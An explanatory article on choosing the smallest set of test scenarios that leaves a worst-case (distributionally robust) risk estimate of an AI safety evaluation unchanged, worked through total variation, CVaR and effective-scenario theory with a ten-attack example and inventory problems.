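# Choosing the smallest set of test scenarios that keeps a worst-case risk estimate unchanged

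## What a worst-case risk estimate is

A worst-case risk estimate is a number that summarises a safety evaluation, usually of an AI model or a product built on one. The evaluator runs the system through a fixed list of test scenarios, records how much harm it does in each, and computes the largest average harm that any plausible mix of those scenarios would produce. The list often has hundreds or thousands of scenarios, but the estimate may depend on only a small part of them. Scenario reduction is the search for a shorter list that gives the same estimate. Much of its theory comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research about making decisions without knowing the exact probabilities.

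### Scenarios, losses and weights

AI evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or situations and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Each test condition is called a scenario, and may be a prompt, an attack applied to a task, or a simulated situation. The full list of scenarios is a suite, and a red-team suite is written to provoke bad behaviour.

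The loss in a scenario is the harm the evaluator measures there. For example, an evaluator might test a coding assistant against ten kinds of attack, each designed to make it reveal a password, and try each attack twenty times. If the assistant reveals the password in 18 of the 20 trials of one attack, the loss in that scenario is 0.9.

That definition leaves the evaluator to choose what counts as a successful attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some studies count an attack as successful if one trial succeeds, and others if any of several hundred trials does. An attack that succeeds in 1% of single trials has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 trials, so the same system can look nearly safe or nearly defenceless depending on the evaluator's choice. In the password example, the loss is always the share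 of single trials that fail.

The evaluator needs weights to combine the ten losses into one number. The nominal weights are the probabilities the evaluator gives to the scenarios before allowing for error in those probabilities. They are often equal, so each of ten scenarios gets 0.1. The expected loss is the sum of the losses, each multiplied by its weight.

Weighting every prompt equally makes the average depend on how many prompts the suite contains for each category. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a suite of 160 prompts, ten for each of sixteen kinds of forbidden use. A plain average over that suite gives each category one sixteenth of the total weight, whatever its share of real misuse. If one category had twenty prompts instead of ten, its weight would nearly double, even if the system and its real-world use stayed the same.

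Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a red-team suite's attack success rate is an estimate of something only once somebody has specified which attacks the system will face and how often, and that much red teaming never tries to do this. It serves instead as an "existence proof", in which testers look for examples of bad behaviour where they expect to find them. A suite built this way is a good record of what the testers thought of, but it isn't a sample of real use.

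Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a large collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another, and less than 0.06 against the real queries. This is limited evidence that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, because the conversations were mostly ordinary use. As Kaur acknowledges, an adversarial suite could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what attackers send. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

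Kaur's logical point doesn't depend on the measurement. Suppose the system fails only on one kind of request that is almost absent from the suite but makes up nearly all of real use. The system then passes nearly every test but fails constantly once deployed. Good performance under the test weights therefore puts no upper limit on harm under the real weights, unless the evaluator adds an assumption that links the two.

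### The ambiguity set

An ambiguity set is one way to write such an assumption down. It is the set of all the probability distributions over the scenarios that the evaluator is willing to consider. Zhou and Bayraksan, in *Effective Scenarios in Distributionally Robust Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give the standard construction. Call the nominal weights q, choose a measure of distance Δ between distributions, and admit every distribution p that lies close enough to q:

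P = { p : Δ(p, q) ≤ ρ, Σ pᵢ = 1, pᵢ ≥ 0 for every scenario i }

The number ρ is the radius. At ρ = 0 the evaluator trusts the nominal weights completely, and under any true distance P contains only q. A larger ρ allows more distributions. Evaluators can measure distance with, for example, total variation, which the ten-test example below uses, or the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how different the scenarios are from one another.

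Write hᵢ for the loss in scenario i. The worst-case risk estimate is the largest expected loss over the ambiguity set:

R = max over p in P of Σ pᵢhᵢ

A distribution in P that attains this maximum is a worst-case distribution, and there may be more than one. Only the weights vary, since the losses are fixed measurements.

The usual reason for taking the maximum over the candidate distributions, rather than the average, is that an excellent average can hide rare, severe failures, and some of the conditions the system will meet are adversarial (Navaie, 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*). Someone who wants the password will find the attack that works and repeat it instead of trying all ten equally often, which shifts the real weights towards the high losses.

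An ambiguity set of this kind can only reweight scenarios already in the suite, so "worst case" here means the worst mix of the known tests. An attack that nobody wrote down gets no probability. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can cover the range of possible inputs to a capable AI system, because that range is effectively unbounded.

Distributionally robust optimisation also involves a decision x, such as how much stock to hold, that affects each loss hᵢ(x). The problem is to choose the x that minimises the worst-case expected loss: min over x of max over p in P of Σ pᵢhᵢ(x). *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a game between a controller who minimises cost and an adversary who maximises it, where the adversary can be an attacker, nature, or a change in conditions. The study of effective scenarios, those whose removal changes the answer,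 developed in this setting. In a fixed-system evaluation, such as a safety evaluation of a finished system, the system does not change when scenarios are removed, so there is no x to choose and only the maximum over p remains.

### Ten tests, four estimates

Suppose the evaluator of the coding assistant has run all ten attacks and found losses of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. Each attack has a nominal weight of 0.1. Four common ways of turning these losses and weights into one figure give quite different answers.

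The mean is the expected loss under the nominal weights. The losses add up to 3.35, so the mean is 0.335.

The maximum is 0.9, the loss of the worst scenario. It is also a worst-case risk estimate for an evaluator who rules out no distribution, since the worst distribution then puts all its probability on scenario 1. The maximum is cautious but fragile, because a single badly written test can determine it. In the suite of 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, some categories had success rates of 0.8 to 0.94 with no attack applied. One of these categories contained questions, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully, that a model could answer without breaking any reasonable reading of the rules. The maximum over such a suite might well be the loss on a harmless question.

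Between the mean and the maximum lies the average over a tail. This takes two definitions. The value-at-risk, or VaR, is a quantile of the losses: at the 70% level it is the smallest loss that at least 70% of the probability does not exceed. Seven of the ten scenarios have losses of 0.4 or less, so the VaR is 0.4. The conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the tail beyond that point. Here the worst 30% consists of exactly three scenarios, and the CVaR is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.733. (When the cut falls in the middle of a scenario's weight, only the part beyond the cut counts.)

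CVaR fits the same formula as the maximum, with an ambiguity set that contains every distribution giving each scenario at most its nominal weight divided by 0.3. In this suite that cap is one third, so the worst distribution puts one third on each of the three scenarios with the highest losses and zero on the rest.

The fourth estimate uses the total variation distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. For a finite suite, this equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the scenario probabilities, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. A total variation ball of radius 0.3 around the nominal weights contains every distribution reachable from them by moving at most 0.3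 of probability.

The worst case over that ball takes no solver. To raise the expected loss as much as possible, take probability from where the loss is lowest and put it where the loss is highest:

1. Take 0.1 from scenario 10 (loss 0), 0.1 from scenario 9 (loss 0.05) and 0.1 from scenario 8 (loss 0.1). This lowers the expected loss by 0 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015.
2. Add the 0.3 to scenario 1 (loss 0.9). This raises the expected loss by 0.27.
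3. The result is 0.335 − 0.015 + 0.27 = 0.59.

The table sets out the weights behind each figure.

| Scenario | Loss | Mean (nominal weights) | Maximum | CVaR, worst 30% | Total variation, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
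| 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Estimate** | | **0.335** | **0.9** | **0.733** | **0.59** |

Scenarios 7 and 8 have the same loss, so the evaluator could also have taken the last 0.1 from scenario 7, or a little from each. All of these worst-case distributions give 0.59, so a scenario may have a zero in the last column only because of which distribution the evaluator chose.

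The 30% in the CVaR and the 0.3 in the total variation ball express different degrees of caution. The CVaR weights raise the probability of each of three scenarios from 0.1 to one third. This moves 0.7 of probability in all, so the weights lie far outside the ball of radius 0.3. This larger shift makes the CVaR higher, even though the ball allows more weight on scenario 1.

The survey relates the radius to a model from robust statistics in which a fixed fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary, unknown source. On that reading, a radius of 0.3 means that up to three in ten attacks on the assistant might follow a pattern that the nominal weights miss entirely. If those three in ten were all attack 1 and the rest followed the nominal weights, the expected loss would be 0.7 × 0.335 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.505. The worst case over the ball is higher, at 0.59, because the ball also contains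 harsher mixes that leave out the least harmful attacks.

The estimate changes considerably with the radius. It is 0.425 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.51 at ρ = 0.2, and it reaches its maximum of 0.9 at ρ = 0.9. The ten losses don't help the evaluator choose a radius. That choice requires knowing how real attacks differ from the suite, and Kaur notes that public data on this are largely missing. A worst-case risk estimate is hard to interpret without its distance and radius, and estimates with different radii are not comparable.

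### Why evaluators want smaller suites

Each run of a scenario costs money. *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security vulnerabilities, puts the cost at about 5,000 US dollars for one run of its 353 tasks with nine models and two agent programs. It cites this recurring expense as a reason to attempt fewer tasks, but the saving seems too small to matter, at less than a dollar per attempt.

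But a single attempt cannot measure a failure rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 299 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the true rate is 1%, and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. At the same price per attempt, repeating the *SecProbe* run 299 times would cost about $1.5 million.

Those prices cover only computation. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a cost study of security agents, leaves analyst review time out of its dollar totals. Where a person has to read a transcript to decide whether the system did harm, each trial adds more reading, and a fall in the price of model calls does not reduce the cost of expert graders.

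Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before developers decide on a release. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cheaper testing of AI agents, allows for dozens of evaluation runs in one development cycle. A smaller test suite would mainly help with these repeated runs. It saves little on the first run, because the evaluator generally learns which losses are low by measuring them. On later runs, the evaluator could skip the scenarios that didn't affect the estimate, provided that the new version still fails in roughly the same places as the old one.

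## What it means to remove a scenario without changing the estimate

An evaluator who wants to skip scenarios on later runs has to know which ones the estimate depends on. They can check by removing a scenario and recomputing the estimate, but the result can depend on how they remove it. In the suite of ten attacks, at radius 0.3, one way of removing the three least harmful attacks leaves the estimate at 0.59, and another raises it to 0.68.

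### The assessment problem

Hamed Rahimian, Güzin Bayraksan and Tito Homem-de-Mello, who work on optimisation under uncertainty, gave the standard definition in *Identifying Effective Scenarios in Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programs with Total Variation Distance*, published in 2019. To remove a scenario, in their sense, is to force its probability to zero. Everything else about the ambiguity set stays as it was, including the nominal weights, the distance and the radius. If F is the set of scenarios to remove, the distributions still allowed are

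P(F) = { p in P : pᵢ = 0 for every scenario i in F }

The assessment problem is the original problem with this smaller set in place of P:

min over x of max over p in P(F) of Σ pᵢhᵢ(x)

F is effective if the assessment problem has a lower optimal value than the original problem, and ineffective if the two values are equal. The same definition applies to a single scenario, with F containing only that scenario. In a fixed-system evaluation, the assessment problem reduces to finding R(F), the largest expected loss over P(F).

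The definition mentions only a fall in the value because the value cannot rise. Every distribution in P(F) also belongs to P, so the maximum over P(F) cannot exceed the maximum over P. *Identifying Effective Scenarios in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Bayraksan, Rahimian and Homem-de-Mello, 2018) extends the argument to problems with a decision. The worst-case cost of the original best x is no higher in the assessment problem than before, and switching to the best x for the assessment problem cannot raise it. Removing the wrong scenarios therefore makes the estimate too low, and the system looks safer than it would on the full suite.

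Removing too many scenarios can leave P(F) empty. Under total variation, this happens when the removed scenarios' total nominal weight exceeds the radius, because setting their probabilities to zero would move more probability than the radius allows. The worst-case value is then minus infinity by convention, so F counts as effective. Each attack in the suite has a weight of 0.1, so at radius 0.3 at most three can be removed without changing the estimate, even if nine of the ten never succeed.

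At radius 0, no scenario with a positive weight can be removed. This includes an attack with a loss of zero, even though it adds nothing to the average. Removing it would mean moving its tenth of the weight to some other scenario, which an evaluator who trusts the nominal weights completely has ruled out.

### Removal and deletion

Rahimian, Bayraksan and Homem-de-Mello (2021) point out in *Effective Scenarios in Multistage Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the assessment problem keeps every possible outcome in the list and only sets some of their probabilities to zero. An evaluator working in a spreadsheet is more likely to delete the rows, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, and rerun the calculation. This method, deletion with renormalisation, generally gives a different answer.

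Removing scenarios 8, 9 and 10 means moving all 0.3 of their probability elsewhere, which uses the whole radius. The worst-case distribution worked out earlier already moves all of it to scenario 1, so the estimate stays at 0.59.

Deletion goes differently:

1. The seven surviving scenarios get a weight of 1/7 each, so their mean loss is 0.457. The mean of the full suite was 0.335.
2. The evaluator now has a fresh radius of 0.3 to use. The cheapest probability to move is 0.143 from scenario 7, 0.143 from scenario 6 and the last 0.014 from scenario 5, which lowers the expected loss by 0.047.
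3. Adding that 0.3 to scenario 1 raises the expected loss by 0.27, for a result of 0.457 − 0.047 + 0.27 = 0.68.

The renormalised weights are 0.3 away from the original ones, on the edge of the original ball. After deletion, a second ball of the same size is centred on these renormalised weights. The distribution behind the 0.68 gives no probability to scenarios 6 to 10, so it is 0.5 away from the original nominal weights, well beyond what the evaluator had agreed to consider.

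A formula in Homem-de-Mello, Rahimian and Bayraksan (2019), *Effective Scenarios in Multistage Stochastic Optimization*, locates the mistake more precisely. Let Q be the total nominal weight of the removed scenarios. Under total variation, when Q is no larger than ρ and ρ is below 1,

R(F) = ρ × (highest kept loss) + (1 − ρ) × (CVaR of the kept losses at level (ρ − Q)/(1 − Q))

The CVaR here uses the renormalised weights, so rescaling is part of the correct calculation. Deletion's error is that it uses the wrong level. For the three removed attacks, Q equals ρ, so the correct level is 0 and the CVaR is the plain average of the seven kept losses, 0.457. That gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.457 = 0.59. Deletion keeps the level at 0.3, so after removing three attacks from the low end, it also discards the lowest 30% of the seven-scenario suite, which raises the average to 0.586.

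Deletion also distorts the CVaR over the worst 30%, raising it from 0.733 to 0.79, because that tail now covers about two scenarios instead of three. Removal does not change it. The maximum stays at 0.9 under both operations because it does not depend on the weights.

An evaluator who removes scenarios therefore has to keep a record of their nominal weights. The calculation does not use the removed scenarios' losses, but a team that has only the seven remaining attacks, with no record that the other three held 30% of the weight, cannot reproduce the 0.59.

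### A zero that matters

Solving the original problem produces a worst-case distribution, which usually assigns zero probability to some scenarios. When the problem includes a decision, removing those scenarios can change the estimate, even though the solution already satisfies the constraint that removal would add.

Bayraksan and colleagues show this with a small inventory problem. A manager must decide how many vaccines, x, to produce. Each unit costs 2 to make and sells for 3, and unsold units earn nothing. Demand will be 2, 5 or 1, with nominal weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The ambiguity set contains every distribution over the three demands. If demand is d, the manager's cost is 2x − 3 × min(x, d), where a negative cost is a profit.

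| Demand | Nominal weight | Cost if x = 1 | Cost if x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A manager who makes one unit always sells it, for a cost of −1. If the manager makes two units and demand is only 1, the cost is +1. Making one unit (x = 1) is therefore the best choice against the worst case, with a value of −1. The worst-case distribution that Bayraksan and colleagues report assigns probability 0.5 to a demand of 2, 0.5 to a demand of 5, and zero to a demand of 1.

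If we remove the demand of 1, which has zero probability in both the nominal weights and that worst-case distribution, the manager can safely make two units. The optimal value then falls from −1 to −2, so this scenario is effective despite its zero probability. The other two demands, with a probability of one half each, are ineffective whether we remove them separately or together, because a possible demand of 1 is enough by itself to limit the manager to one unit.

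At x = 1 all three demands give the same cost, so every distribution is a worst-case distribution and the reported one is arbitrary. The demand of 1 matters because it makes x = 2 a poor choice, not because of its cost at x = 1.

A developer who tunes a system against a test suite is in the same position as the manager. Suppose the developer sets a content filter's strictness to minimise the worst-case risk estimate. An attack may have zero probability in the worst-case distribution at the chosen setting and still be the reason the developer did not choose a looser setting.

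### When the probabilities can be trusted

Zhou and Bayraksan prove three propositions about what can be inferred from worst-case probabilities. The propositions hold for any distance if the ambiguity set is non-empty, closed and bounded, and each loss is a convex function of x (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that a local minimum is also a global one). Each proposition concerns the set of all worst-case distributions at an optimal decision x*.

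**Proposition 1.** If every worst-case distribution gives a scenario positive probability, the scenario is effective.

Suppose, for contradiction, that such a scenario were ineffective. Removing it would then leave the optimal value unchanged. Removal can't raise the worst-case cost at x*, and that cost can't fall below the optimal value. The worst-case cost at x* is therefore also unchanged, so some distribution attains it while giving the scenario zero probability. That distribution belongs to the original ambiguity set, so it was already a worst-case distribution, which contradicts the assumption.

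**Proposition 2.** If every worst-case distribution gives a scenario zero probability, the scenario is ineffective, and all such scenarios are ineffective together.

All the worst-case distributions at x* survive the removal, so the worst-case cost at x* stays the same. The proof must also show that no other decision becomes better than x*, as happened to the vaccine manager when a scenario was removed. Zhou and Bayraksan show this with subgradients, which generalise slopes to functions with corners. The subgradients of the worst-case cost at x* are the convex hull (all the weighted averages) of the slopes of the expected loss under the different worst-case distributions. Because the removal keeps all of these distributions, it keeps all the subgradients. No direction led downhill from x* before the removal, so none does afterwards, and because the function is convex, no decision further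 away has a lower cost either.

The inventory problem fails this condition. From x = 1, an extra unit lowers the cost by 1 if demand is 2 or 5 and raises it by 2 if demand is 1. Removing the demand of 1 eliminates the worst-case distributions that put probability on it, which are the only ones under which an extra unit can raise the expected cost.

**Proposition 3.** If some worst-case distribution assigns zero probability to an effective scenario or positive probability to an ineffective one, then there is more than one worst-case distribution.

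This follows from Propositions 1 and 2. If there were only one worst-case distribution, each scenario's probability would be either always positive or always zero, so one of those propositions would determine its status. When the worst-case distribution is unique, the evaluator can therefore determine each scenario's status by checking whether its probability is zero.

Uniqueness is hard to confirm, though. In their experiments with the Wasserstein distance, Zhou and Bayraksan never found a case where they could easily identify a unique solution, and they note that checking for one can mean solving another optimisation problem. Under total variation, exceptions to uniqueness are easier to spot. The important one, according to Homem-de-Mello and colleagues, is when several scenarios are tied exactly at the VaR. Scenarios 7 and 8 of the suite are tied in this way, both with a loss of 0.1.

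The propositions also show that some ambiguity sets rule out exact reduction before any tests are run. Some distances exclude every distribution that gives zero probability to a scenario with a positive nominal weight. Every worst-case distribution then includes all such scenarios, so they are all effective by Proposition 1. Other distances exclude every distribution that gives positive probability to a scenario with a nominal weight of zero. Those scenarios are ineffective by Proposition 2, and no calculation is needed to identify them.

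Removing scenarios can leave the optimal value unchanged but still change which decisions are optimal. Bayraksan and colleagues prove that when an ineffective set is removed, every optimal decision stays optimal, but other decisions can become optimal too. Imagine a filter with a looseness setting x between 0 and 1. Attack A succeeds half the time at any setting, and attack B succeeds with probability x. If the evaluator rules out no distribution over the attacks, the worst case is the larger of 0.5 and x, so the lowest achievable worst case is 0.5, at any setting up to 0.5. Removing attack B leaves this value at 0.5, so B is ineffective. But a developer who tunes the filter on attack A alone has no reason to avoid x = 1, where attack B always succeeds. Rahimian and colleagues mention a related concept, the supporting constraint, whose definition depends on whether the optimal decision changes.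 Someone who tunes a system on the reduced suite should also care whether the optimal decision changes.

### The rule for a fixed system

Most of this difficulty disappears in a fixed-system evaluation, because the measured losses don't depend on which scenarios are chosen. A set F of scenarios is then removable if and only if some worst-case distribution gives every scenario in F zero probability.

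Both directions take a line or two. If such a distribution exists, it satisfies the constraints of the assessment problem and has an expected loss of R. So R(F) is at least R, and since removal cannot raise the estimate, the two are equal. Conversely, if R(F) equals R, the distribution that attains R(F) has an expected loss of R and belongs to the original ambiguity set. It is therefore a worst-case distribution, and it gives F zero probability. (The same step appears inside the proof of Proposition 1.)

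One worst-case distribution is enough to show that scenarios are removable, whereas Proposition 2 needs all worst-case distributions to agree. Whichever worst-case distribution a solver returns, the scenarios with zero probability in it can all be removed together. The distribution found earlier for total variation has zeros at scenarios 8, 9 and 10, so those three are removable, even though the evaluator could have chosen another distribution. Similarly, if the vaccine manager had already committed to x = 1, the demand of 1 would be removable, and so would any two of the three demands.

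A positive probability in one worst-case distribution does not prove that a scenario is effective. Scenario 7 has a probability of 0.1 in the distribution that gives scenario 8 zero probability, but another worst-case distribution gives zero to scenario 7 instead. Only a scenario with positive probability in every worst-case distribution is certain to be effective. In this suite, those are scenarios 1 to 6.

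A set of kept scenarios is a preserving set exactly when some worst-case distribution assigns all its probability to scenarios in that set. Finding a preserving set of the smallest size therefore means finding a worst-case distribution that gives non-zero probability to as few scenarios as possible.

### Removing several scenarios at once

Whether scenarios can be removed individually without changing the estimate doesn't determine whether they can be removed together. The table shows the result of removing various sets of attacks from the ten-attack suite under total variation at radius 0.3.

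| Scenarios removed | Their nominal weight | Estimate after removal | Status of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.59 | Ineffective |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.59 | Ineffective |
| 9 and 10 | 0.2 | 0.59 | Ineffective |
| 7, 9 and 10 | 0.3 | 0.59 | Ineffective |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 0.3 | 0.59 | Ineffective |
| 7 and 8 | 0.2 | 0.585 | Effective |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.58 | Effective |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | Effective |
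| 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 0.4 | No distribution left | Effective |

Either scenario 7 or scenario 8, the attacks with a loss of 0.1, can be removed without changing the estimate, but not both. Taking all the probability off both uses 0.2 of the radius. That leaves only 0.1 for moving probability away from the two least harmful attacks, so scenario 9, with a loss of 0.05, keeps its full weight. The expected loss before the transfer to scenario 1 then falls by 0.02 instead of 0.015, and the estimate becomes 0.585.

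Bayraksan and colleagues give the general rules. Removing more scenarios only adds constraints, so enlarging the removed set never raises the value. Every subset of an ineffective set is therefore ineffective, and adding scenarios to an effective set leaves it effective. The union of two ineffective sets may be effective or ineffective. Only Proposition 2 guarantees that the union is ineffective, and it applies to scenarios with zero probability in every worst-case distribution, which in this suite are scenarios 9 and 10.

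The most harmful scenarios can also be removable one at a time but not together. Bayraksan and colleagues describe a lot-sizing problem in which a firm chooses an order quantity and pays 1 per unit ordered, 4 per unit of shortage and 8 per unit left over. Demand can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, with nominal weights of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the total variation radius is 0.15. The best order is 2 units, with a worst-case cost of 5.2. At that order, demands of 1 and 4 have the highest cost, 10 each. Neither has any nominal weight, so removing one uses up none of the radius, and the full 0.15 can still go to the other. Each is therefore ineffective on its own. If both are removed, the 0.15 goes to a demand of 3, which costs only 6, and the optimal value drops to 4.6.

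These examples show that we cannot test each scenario separately and then drop every one whose removal leaves the estimate unchanged. In the ten-attack suite, that procedure would drop scenarios 7, 8, 9 and 10. Together they hold 0.4 of the nominal weight, which is more than the radius allows us to remove, so no distribution would be left to evaluate.

A sequential version does work. The evaluator tries removing each scenario in turn, in addition to those already removed, and makes the removal permanent only if the estimate stays the same. One pass is enough, because a scenario that cannot be removed at one stage cannot be removed later, when more scenarios are missing. For ten scenarios this takes ten calculations, compared with 1,023 to test every non-empty subset. Zhou and Bayraksan consider solving the problem again even once per scenario too much computation for large problems with a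 decision, and later methods are designed to avoid it. For a fixed suite under total variation, each calculation is just the sorting and shifting of probability shown above.

The pass ends with a minimal preserving set, meaning that removing any of its scenarios would change the estimate. This set is not unique, and the order in which the evaluator tries removing scenarios determines which one the pass finds. If the evaluator tries scenario 7 before scenario 8, the pass leaves scenarios 1 to 6 and 8. In the opposite order, it leaves scenarios 1 to 7. Both sets have seven scenarios and give an estimate of 0.59, but the six scenarios they share are not enough to preserve it.

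Minimal sets can also differ in size. Suppose the evaluator had entered scenario 8 as two variants, each with a loss of 0.1 and a nominal weight of 0.05, for a suite of eleven. After scenarios 9 and 10 are removed, 0.1 of the radius remains, enough to cover either scenario 7 or both variants. Removing scenario 7 leaves eight scenarios, while removing both variants leaves seven. Both sets are minimal, but only the set of seven is minimum. A pass that tries removing scenario 7 first will miss the smaller set.

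## Exact removal under total variation, CVaR and related measures

Removing scenarios one at a time until no more can be removed gives a preserving set, but a poor order can leave it larger than necessary. Under total variation, the worst-case weights follow a simple pattern that determines the best order, so an evaluator of a fixed system can find a minimum preserving set by sorting the scenarios once.

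### The estimate as a mix of two measures

As in the ten-attack calculation, the worst case over a total variation ball moves ρ of probability from the lowest losses to the highest. The 1 − ρ that stays in place covers the worst 1 − ρ of the nominal distribution. Its average loss is therefore the CVaR at level ρ, and it contributes (1 − ρ) times that average to the expected loss. The probability that moved contributes ρ times the highest loss. Together they give

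R = ρ × max h + (1 − ρ) × CVaR_ρ[h]

Bayraksan and colleagues credit this identity to Jiang and Guan. It gives R(F) when no scenarios are removed, and it holds for radii between 0 and 1. At radius 0 the estimate is the mean, and at radius 1 or more it is the maximum.

At radius 0.3, the CVaR in the formula averages the worst 70% of the ten-attack suite. It is easy to confuse with the CVaR of 0.733 calculated earlier, which is at level 0.7 and averages only the worst 30%.

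The identity also shows how fast the estimate grows with the radius. Zhou and Bayraksan give the rate as the highest loss minus the VaR at level ρ. At radius 0.3 the rate is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so increasing the radius to 0.31 raises the estimate from 0.59 to 0.598.

### Four groups of scenarios

VaR_ρ, the VaR at level ρ, is the loss at which the probability removed, starting from the lowest losses, reaches ρ. Scenarios with lower losses then have no probability left, while those with higher losses keep all of theirs. In the ten-attack suite, scenarios 9 and 10 have a total probability of 0.2, and the tied scenarios 7 and 8 raise the total to 0.4. The total passes 0.3 at the tied loss of 0.1, so VaR_0.3 is 0.1.

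Bayraksan and colleagues use this value and the maximum to sort the scenarios into four groups. The table describes each group when every scenario has a positive nominal weight and VaR_ρ is below the maximum.

| Loss in the scenario | Probability in a worst-case distribution | Status | Scenarios at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below VaR_ρ | Zero | Ineffective, also when removed together | 9, 10 |
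| Equal to VaR_ρ | At most the nominal weight | Depends on the radius left over | 7, 8 |
| Between VaR_ρ and the maximum | Exactly the nominal weight | Effective | 2 to 6 |
| Equal to the maximum | At least the nominal weight | Effective | 1 |

The probabilities in the second group must add up to the nominal weight at or below VaR_ρ, minus ρ. Here the sum is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which can be split between scenarios 7 and 8 in any proportion. All of ρ is added to the top group's nominal weight, so scenario 1 has probability 0.4.

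Three of the four groups need no further calculation. A scenario below VaR_ρ has zero probability in every worst-case distribution, and a scenario above it has positive probability in every one, so the general propositions about worst-case probabilities cover both cases. The same is true when there is a decision x to optimise, with the losses taken at an optimal decision. The 2019 paper that introduced the conditions calls them easy to check because the analyst solves the problem once and does not have to solve it again for each scenario.

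**Ties at VaR_ρ.** If only one scenario has a loss equal to VaR_ρ, it is effective when its worst-case probability is positive. If every scenario with that loss has zero worst-case probability, they are all ineffective. This happens when the radius is just large enough to remove all their probability. At radius 0.2, for example, scenarios 9 and 10 lose all their probability and no other scenario loses any. VaR_0.2 is then 0.05, and scenario 9, the only one with that loss, can be removed.

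The difficult case is a tie in which the group keeps some probability. Bayraksan and colleagues give a further condition for this case, which compares VaR_ρ with the VaR of the remaining scenarios at an adjusted level. For a fixed system, a tied scenario is ineffective on its own if its weight is no more than ρ minus the total weight below VaR_ρ. Scenario 7 has a weight of 0.1, which equals the limit of 0.3 − 0.2, so it can be removed. At radius 0.25 the limit would be 0.05, and both tied scenarios would be effective. Software that stores 0.1 as an approximate decimal can misclassify a scenario whose weight exactly equals the limit, but counting in whole tenths avoids this error.

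**A scenario that weighs more than ρ.** Such a scenario is always effective, whatever its loss.

When the radius ρ is larger than the total weight of the scenarios below the highest loss, VaR_ρ equals that loss, and all the probability can move to the scenarios that have it. The second and fourth groups are then the same, and the third is empty. A scenario with the highest loss may then not be effective. Zhou and Bayraksan list two conditions, either of which guarantees that it is. Either the scenario weighs more than ρ, or no other scenario has the highest loss.

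Suppose attack 2 also had a loss of 0.9. At radius 0.85 the estimate is 0.9, because the eight lower scenarios hold only 0.8 of the weight. If the evaluator removed attack 2, 0.9 of the weight would have to move to the remaining top attack. That exceeds the radius, so 0.05 would stay on attack 3 and the estimate would fall to 0.885. From radius 0.9 upwards, the evaluator can remove either of the two top attacks but not both.

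A scenario with no nominal weight is ineffective if its loss is below the maximum, because the worst-case distribution gives it no probability. If it alone has the highest loss, it is effective at any positive radius, because the worst-case distribution moves probability to it. If it shares the highest loss with other scenarios, its status may need a separate calculation, as with the demands of 1 and 4 in the lot-sizing problem.

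### A minimum preserving set from one sort

The following procedure for a fixed system is derived here from the group weights and is not a published algorithm. It assumes a radius below 1 and positive nominal weights.

1. Sort the scenarios from the lowest loss to the highest. Where losses are equal, put the lightest scenario first.
2. Go down the list and remove each scenario as long as the total removed weight does not exceed ρ. Stop at the first one that does not fit.
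3. Keep the rest, along with a record of the removed nominal weights.

If VaR_ρ is below the maximum, every preserving set must contain all the scenarios above VaR_ρ, because each has positive probability in every worst-case distribution. The procedure already removes everything below VaR_ρ, so a smaller set would have to remove more of the scenarios tied at VaR_ρ. The total probability of the tied scenarios removed must fit within the radius left over, so removing the least probable first removes as many as possible. The same argument applies when VaR_ρ equals the maximum, because the only choice is then among the scenarios tied at the maximum.

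In the ten-attack suite, the procedure removes scenarios 10, 9 and 8 in that order, which brings the running total to 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3. Removing scenario 7 would bring it to 0.4, so the procedure stops and keeps seven scenarios. When scenario 8 appears as two variants of weight 0.05 each, the sort puts both before scenario 7, so the procedure finds the set of seven that a pass in the wrong order would miss.

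Removing the scenarios that a solver gives zero probability is less reliable. A solver may split the remaining 0.1 equally between scenarios 7 and 8, which also gives a worst-case distribution. The evaluator would then remove only two scenarios and keep eight.

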